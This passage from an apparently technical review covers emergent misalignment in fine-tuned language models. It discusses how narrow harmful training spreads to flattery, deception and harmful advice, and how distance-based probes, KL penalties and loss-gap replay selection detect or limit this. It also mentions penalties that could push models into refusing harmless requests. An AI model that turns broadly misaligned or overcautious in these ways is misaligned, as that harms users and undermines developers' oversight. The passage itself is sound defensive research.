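$$-\sqrt{\frac{0.05}{0.05+0.95/20}}\approx-0.72.$$

Distance from the training data may therefore poorly predict how much damage any single prompt will reveal. But the group result applies to choosing a whole set of probes, and it suggests that a hundred prompts near the training data will reveal more damage than a hundred remote ones.

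Part of the correlation may also reflect how open-ended the prompts are, because open-ended prompts leave more room for a harmful answer and tend to lie closer to the three advice datasets. This doesn't explain the results for insecure code, where open-ended prompts did not tend to lie closer to the dataset. The correlations for the four models trained on code ranged from −0.64 to −0.86, even on the unfiltered 2,000 prompts. The judge agreed only moderately with human scores (a correlation of 0.60 on 200 answers), but such noise is more likely to weaken a correlation than to create one.

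### The challenge to the "evil persona"

A popular explanation of emergent misalignment is that fine-tuning gives the model an evil persona, which then answers everything. To test it, Li and colleagues gave the original models such a persona directly, either with a system prompt or by placing eight examples of evil answers before each question. They compared these with the models fine-tuned on insecure code:

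| Source of the bad behavior | Mean correlation with distance | Range over four models | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | −0.75 | −0.86 to −0.64 | 27.7 |
| Evil system prompt | −0.08 | −0.66 to +0.69 | 49.9 |
| Eight evil examples | +0.43 | −0.01 to +0.77 | 17.5 |

Only fine-tuning produced behavior that consistently faded with distance. This is good evidence against a persona that is equally active on every prompt, but weaker evidence against one that some prompts bring out more than others. Dubiński and colleagues describe something close to the second kind when they suggest that models learn "conditional personas". The correlations for the system prompt average near zero because strong ones in opposite directions cancel out, so a persona induced by a prompt can also depend on distance.

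Li and colleagues also found that different bad datasets can push a model in different internal directions. In a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, the directions they extracted after training on medical and financial advice were similar, with an average cosine of 0.77, but the average cosine between the medical and insecure-code directions was −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction from its activations reduced misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3%. If all bad datasets shared one direction, a developer could monitor it and worry less about covering many prompts. This is a single case, but it makes a monitor built from one dataset a risky substitute for probes.

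A prompt's format matters as well as its subject. Putting the same training content in a different format, such as medical advice written as Python functions, reduced the resulting misalignment by an average of 52.5%. A probe can therefore be close to the task because of its format, even if it is about something else.

Distance did not predict the effect of small changes in wording. Li and colleagues made 200 versions of each standard question by adding random tokens at the end. Average scores for versions of the same question varied by 52 to 74 points, depending on the model, and their correlation with distance was close to zero in all three models checked. A direction fitted to a fine-tuned model's scores on the 822 prompts had a higher correlation (0.53 to 0.75), but fitting it requires a fine-tuned model. Each important question should therefore appear among the probes in several wordings.

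### Predicting damage to individual questions

Zhang and colleagues predicted how harmless a model's answer to each question would be after fine-tuning. They used 1,414 everyday questions and 320 from a harmfulness benchmark, with two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models that they fine-tuned on risky financial advice or insecure code. Before fine-tuning, they recorded the activations for each question and measured their squared projections on 150 random directions. They used a lasso regression (a linear model that drops weak predictors) to estimate harmlessness from these 150 numbers.

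The regression's $R^2$ on held-out questions was between 0.22 and 0.52. For everyday questions after training on financial advice, its typical error was about 20 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 26.5 for always guessing the average. The regression is accurate enough to rank candidates for a probe set but not to replace testing.

The regression uses activations from before fine-tuning, but it also needs scores from after it. A developer would have to fine-tune once without a penalty, test the model on a few hundred questions, predict the scores for the rest, and then start again from the original model with the worst-scoring questions among the probes. Li and colleagues' distance requires no trial run, so it takes less compute as a first filter.

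The two studies' findings are fairly consistent. Zhang and colleagues found that the more a question's activations overlapped with those of the training prompts before fine-tuning, the more similarly the two sets of activations shifted during fine-tuning. In a middle layer, a curve fitted to this relation had an $R^2$ of 0.84, compared with 0.03 when they measured overlap with random directions instead. In the last layer it was only 0.26. The relation fits the gradient argument, but a shift in activations isn't necessarily damage. Both studies also used harmful training data, so harmless fine-tuning could affect different prompts most.

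### Near the task or far from it

These results favor probes near the task, as does the experiment with greatest common divisors, in which only alignment examples about divisors prevented flattery on divisor problems. But a prompt's risk also depends on how often users send it. Suppose prompts near the task make up 2% of use and get bad answers 20% of the time, while the other 98% get them 1% of the time. The near prompts then account for 0.4 bad answers per hundred conversations and the others for 0.98, so protecting only the near prompts would leave most of the bad answers in place.

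The toy model reveals another problem. Its outputs are $3a+b$ on the task, $3a$ on ordinary prompts and $3a+0.3b$ on prompts with a cue from the training data. If the penalty is weak enough to let the model learn the whole task, training ends here:

| Prompts under the penalty | $a$ | $b$ | Task | Cued prompts | Ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Cued | −0.14 | 1.43 | 1.00 | 0 | −0.43 |
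| Both, equally | −0.05 | 1.14 | 1.00 | 0.20 | −0.14 |

When the penalty covers only cued prompts, the shared weight overcorrects, and responses to ordinary prompts change in the opposite direction. In a chat model, this might look like refusing harmless requests. Real networks have more than two weights and can probably avoid the conflict, but a penalty on near prompts alone would not require them to.

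The predictions also come from models trained without probes. Once a penalty protects the near prompts, the worst remaining damage may well be elsewhere. It seems sensible to choose extra probes by distance while keeping a random sample of ordinary use in the set.

### Selecting examples by the loss gap

Kaczér and colleagues selected replay examples with the help of models that had already gone wrong. They first fine-tuned copies of the original model on bad datasets other than the one they wanted to defend against. For each pair of prompt and answer in a public instruction dataset, they calculated the loss per token under the original model, $L_0$, and its average over the misaligned copies, $\bar{L}_{\text{mis}}$. The score is the relative gap:

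$$s=\frac{\bar{L}_{\text{mis}}-L_0}{L_0+\varepsilon}.$$

An answer with a loss of 0.5 under the original model and 0.8 under the misaligned ones scores 0.6 if $\varepsilon$ is negligible. If the losses are 2.0 and 2.3, the same gap scores only 0.15. The constant $\varepsilon$ keeps answers with an unusually small $L_0$ from dominating the ranking. Losses of 0.01 and 0.05 would otherwise give a score of 4, but with $\varepsilon=0.1$ (an illustrative value) the score is 0.36.

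Many of the highest-scoring answers were refusals, since misaligned models often comply where the original would refuse. Replaying so many refusals made the models incoherent on general questions more often. Kaczér and colleagues therefore added a filter that drops any answer with a word such as "sorry", "apologize" or "cannot" among its first ten words. The table gives general misalignment when the replayed examples equal 5% of the harmful training data:

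| Model and training data | No replay | Random | Selected | Selected, no refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, code | 4.01% | 0.58% | 0.39% | 0.30% |
| 7B, legal | 25.29% | 2.33% | 2.41% | 0.79% |
| 7B, medical | 19.75% | 4.42% | 3.38% | 1.48% |
| 7B, security | 26.25% | 1.38% | 2.85% | 1.26% |
| 32B, code | 4.18% | 0.83% | 0.21% | 0.33% |
| 32B, legal | 40.83% | 3.21% | 13.77% | 4.01% |
| 32B, medical | 35.42% | 11.33% | 16.74% | 7.89% |
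| 32B, security | 40.83% | 5.26% | 14.36% | 5.68% |

In the smaller model, selection with the filter reduced average misalignment from 2.2% under random replay to 1.0%, and the models still learned the harmful task as well as before. In the larger model, it helped on code and medicine but did slightly worse than random replay on law and security. Selection without the filter did much worse than random replay on three of the larger model's four datasets, perhaps because refusals displaced more varied examples. With 20% or 50% added data, filtered selection beat random replay on all four datasets in the larger model. Each figure comes from one run, so the advantage with 5% added data is promising but not established. Most of the benefit came from replaying any data at all.

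The same score might also rank probes for a KL penalty. If the original model wrote the answers, the expected gap in total loss between a misaligned model and the original is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\left[\log\pi_0(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{mis}}(y\mid x)\right]=\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi_{\text{mis}}\big).$$

The numerator estimates how large the penalty on a prompt would become if training went wrong in a familiar way. A prompt that the misaligned models still answer like the original would add almost nothing to the penalty. This is inferred from the formula, since Kaczér and colleagues selected examples only for replay. The division by $L_0$ has no counterpart in a KL penalty and might be best left out. A developer worried about rare bad habits could also sample answers from the misaligned models and estimate reverse KL. Both versions favor prompts that reveal kinds of damage the misaligned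 copies already show, which is another reason to keep some random probes.

### What a sample can miss

Suppose a developer draws 300 probes at random from real use, and one context, such as messages from people in the middle of a divorce, makes up 0.1% of it. The chance that the sample contains no such message is

$$(1-0.001)^{300}\approx 0.74.$$

With about 3,000 random probes, the chance of including no messages about divorce would fall to 5%. Even then, the sample would contain only about three of them, and a model can learn exceptions for a few examples without preserving its character in other conversations about divorce. Adding such messages deliberately takes far fewer probes, so random sampling is mainly useful for contexts that nobody thought of.

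A test with no failures gives a similarly limited guarantee. If a model gives bad answers at a rate $p$, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent samples is $(1-p)^{300}$. This falls to 5% at $p\approx1\%$, so zero failures rule out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. At a million conversations a day, a rate just below that limit would still mean nearly 10,000 bad answers daily. The 300 samples must also represent real use. Asking eight questions about 40 times each gives a good estimate for those eight questions but very little information about others. Even with representative samples, if 0.1% of conversations were about divorce and the model failed in all of those but nowhere else, a test of 300 would usually include no failures.

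A low average KL can also hide a large change on a single prompt. A mean of 0.01 nats over 1,000 prompts could come from 10 nats on one prompt and zero on the rest. Those 10 nats could be a complete change of behavior or a harmless drift of 0.02 nats per token over 500 tokens, so the developer needs to read the answers with the largest KL as well as check the mean.

Forward KL is less sensitive to new habits. A new bad answer that the model gives 10% of the time adds only about $-\ln 0.9=0.105$ nats, or 0.0005 nats per token over 200 tokens. A developer can find such a habit far more easily by sampling answers from the new model and grading them.

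### A design for the set

The largest part of the set could be ordinary prompts, drawn at random from usage logs where privacy rules permit and otherwise from a public collection. Li and colleagues' filter is useful for measuring character because it removes prompts that are very unlikely to draw a harmful answer. Developers should still keep some of those prompts for the penalty, since the model's manner can also change in translations and summaries.

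Questions about character need to cover each trait separately. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on the eight standard questions, and 68% of the pairs differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviors measured. The eight questions left 40.5% of the variation in the behavior profiles unexplained, and an extended set of 56 left 35.8%. More questions of the same kind add little, so it is better to add questions about deception, flattery or any other behavior the developer wants to keep from changing. Domingues and colleagues drop a behavior from their results if fewer than 100 items remain after they remove those on the training subject, and 100 is a reasonable minimum for a test.

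The next group combines these questions with cues from the task data, such as its system prompt, output format, vocabulary or typical user. Dubiński and colleagues found, using Python templates, that misalignment can remain on such prompts after it disappears from the plain versions. Some of these prompts will be so close to the task that the penalty works against what the model should learn. For example, a request for a family budget in the company's usual report format is a good probe for honesty, but the developer may want the answer to use the new format. In that case the prompt belongs in the test rather than the penalty, because a judge can grade honesty alone.

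For replay or forward KL, the original model should write the answers. *GR-SAP* reports that mixing a public safety dataset into the fine-tuning of Llama 3 raised the average rate of harmful answers from 6.3% to 31.6%. Replaying the model's own unedited answers instead gave 5.9%. Correcting the unsafe answers first, and making these corrected examples half of the replayed data where enough existed, reduced the rate to 0.6%. Training on corrected answers improves the model rather than preserving it, which is often welcome but is a different goal. A KL penalty can't make such corrections, so someone should read a sample of the original model's answers before using the prompts as probes.

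More replay isn't always safer. When the share of replayed data rose from 10% to 30% in training on school mathematics, Llama 3's rate of harmful answers on one jailbreak test rose from 0.9% to 8.1%. *GR-SAP* attributes this to noise in the added data. Developers should test different shares instead of assuming a larger one protects better.

### Cost and overfitting

Selecting the examples takes little compute. Kaczér and colleagues estimate that scoring 10,000 candidates with one original and three misaligned 7-billion-parameter models takes about 0.7 GPU-hours, while 100 fine-tuning runs on 6,000 examples each take about 80 GPU-hours in total. At that rate, training the three misaligned models would add about 2.4 GPU-hours.

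The penalty itself takes more computation. Kaczér and colleagues assume that training on an example takes nine times as much computation as a forward pass (running the model once without updating it). Each probe then takes the equivalent of ten forward passes, nine for the model in training and one for the original. With one probe for every ten task examples of similar length, a run takes about 11% more computation than it would without the penalty. With equal numbers of probes and task examples, it takes slightly more than twice as much. Storing the original model's probabilities in advance saves the tenth pass if the probes and their answers stay the same. Sampling new answers from the model throughout training would take considerably more computation, because the model has to generate them one token at a time.

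If a small set of probes is reused, the model may fit the probes themselves. In a run on 6,000 task examples with one probe for every ten, a set of 300 comes up twice per pass through the data. The penalty can then fall because the model has learned to answer those 300 prompts as before, much as the small Gemma model learned an exception for one trigger word and stayed wrong on others. The developer can avoid most repetition among ordinary prompts by drawing new ones at each step. Questions about character and prompts with cues are harder to produce in large numbers, so for those the developer should regularly compute KL on similar prompts that are not in the penalty. If KL is 0.01 nats on the probes and 0.05 on the others, the model is fitting the probes.

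The final test needs a separate set of prompts, with some subjects, traits and cues that appear nowhere in the penalty prompts. A random split isn't enough, because paraphrases of one question could end up in both sets. The test set also has to be large. When Zhang and colleagues looked for runs that learned the bad advice more thoroughly but behaved better elsewhere, the largest apparent advantage was 19 points out of 100 with 24 everyday questions, but only 4 points with 200.

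The developer also should not use the test set to choose the strength of the penalty. A model that gives bad answers 1% of the time has a 5% chance of giving none in 300 samples. If a developer tests 20 settings that all have this 1% rate, each on 300 new samples, the chance that at least one produces no bad answers is about 63%.
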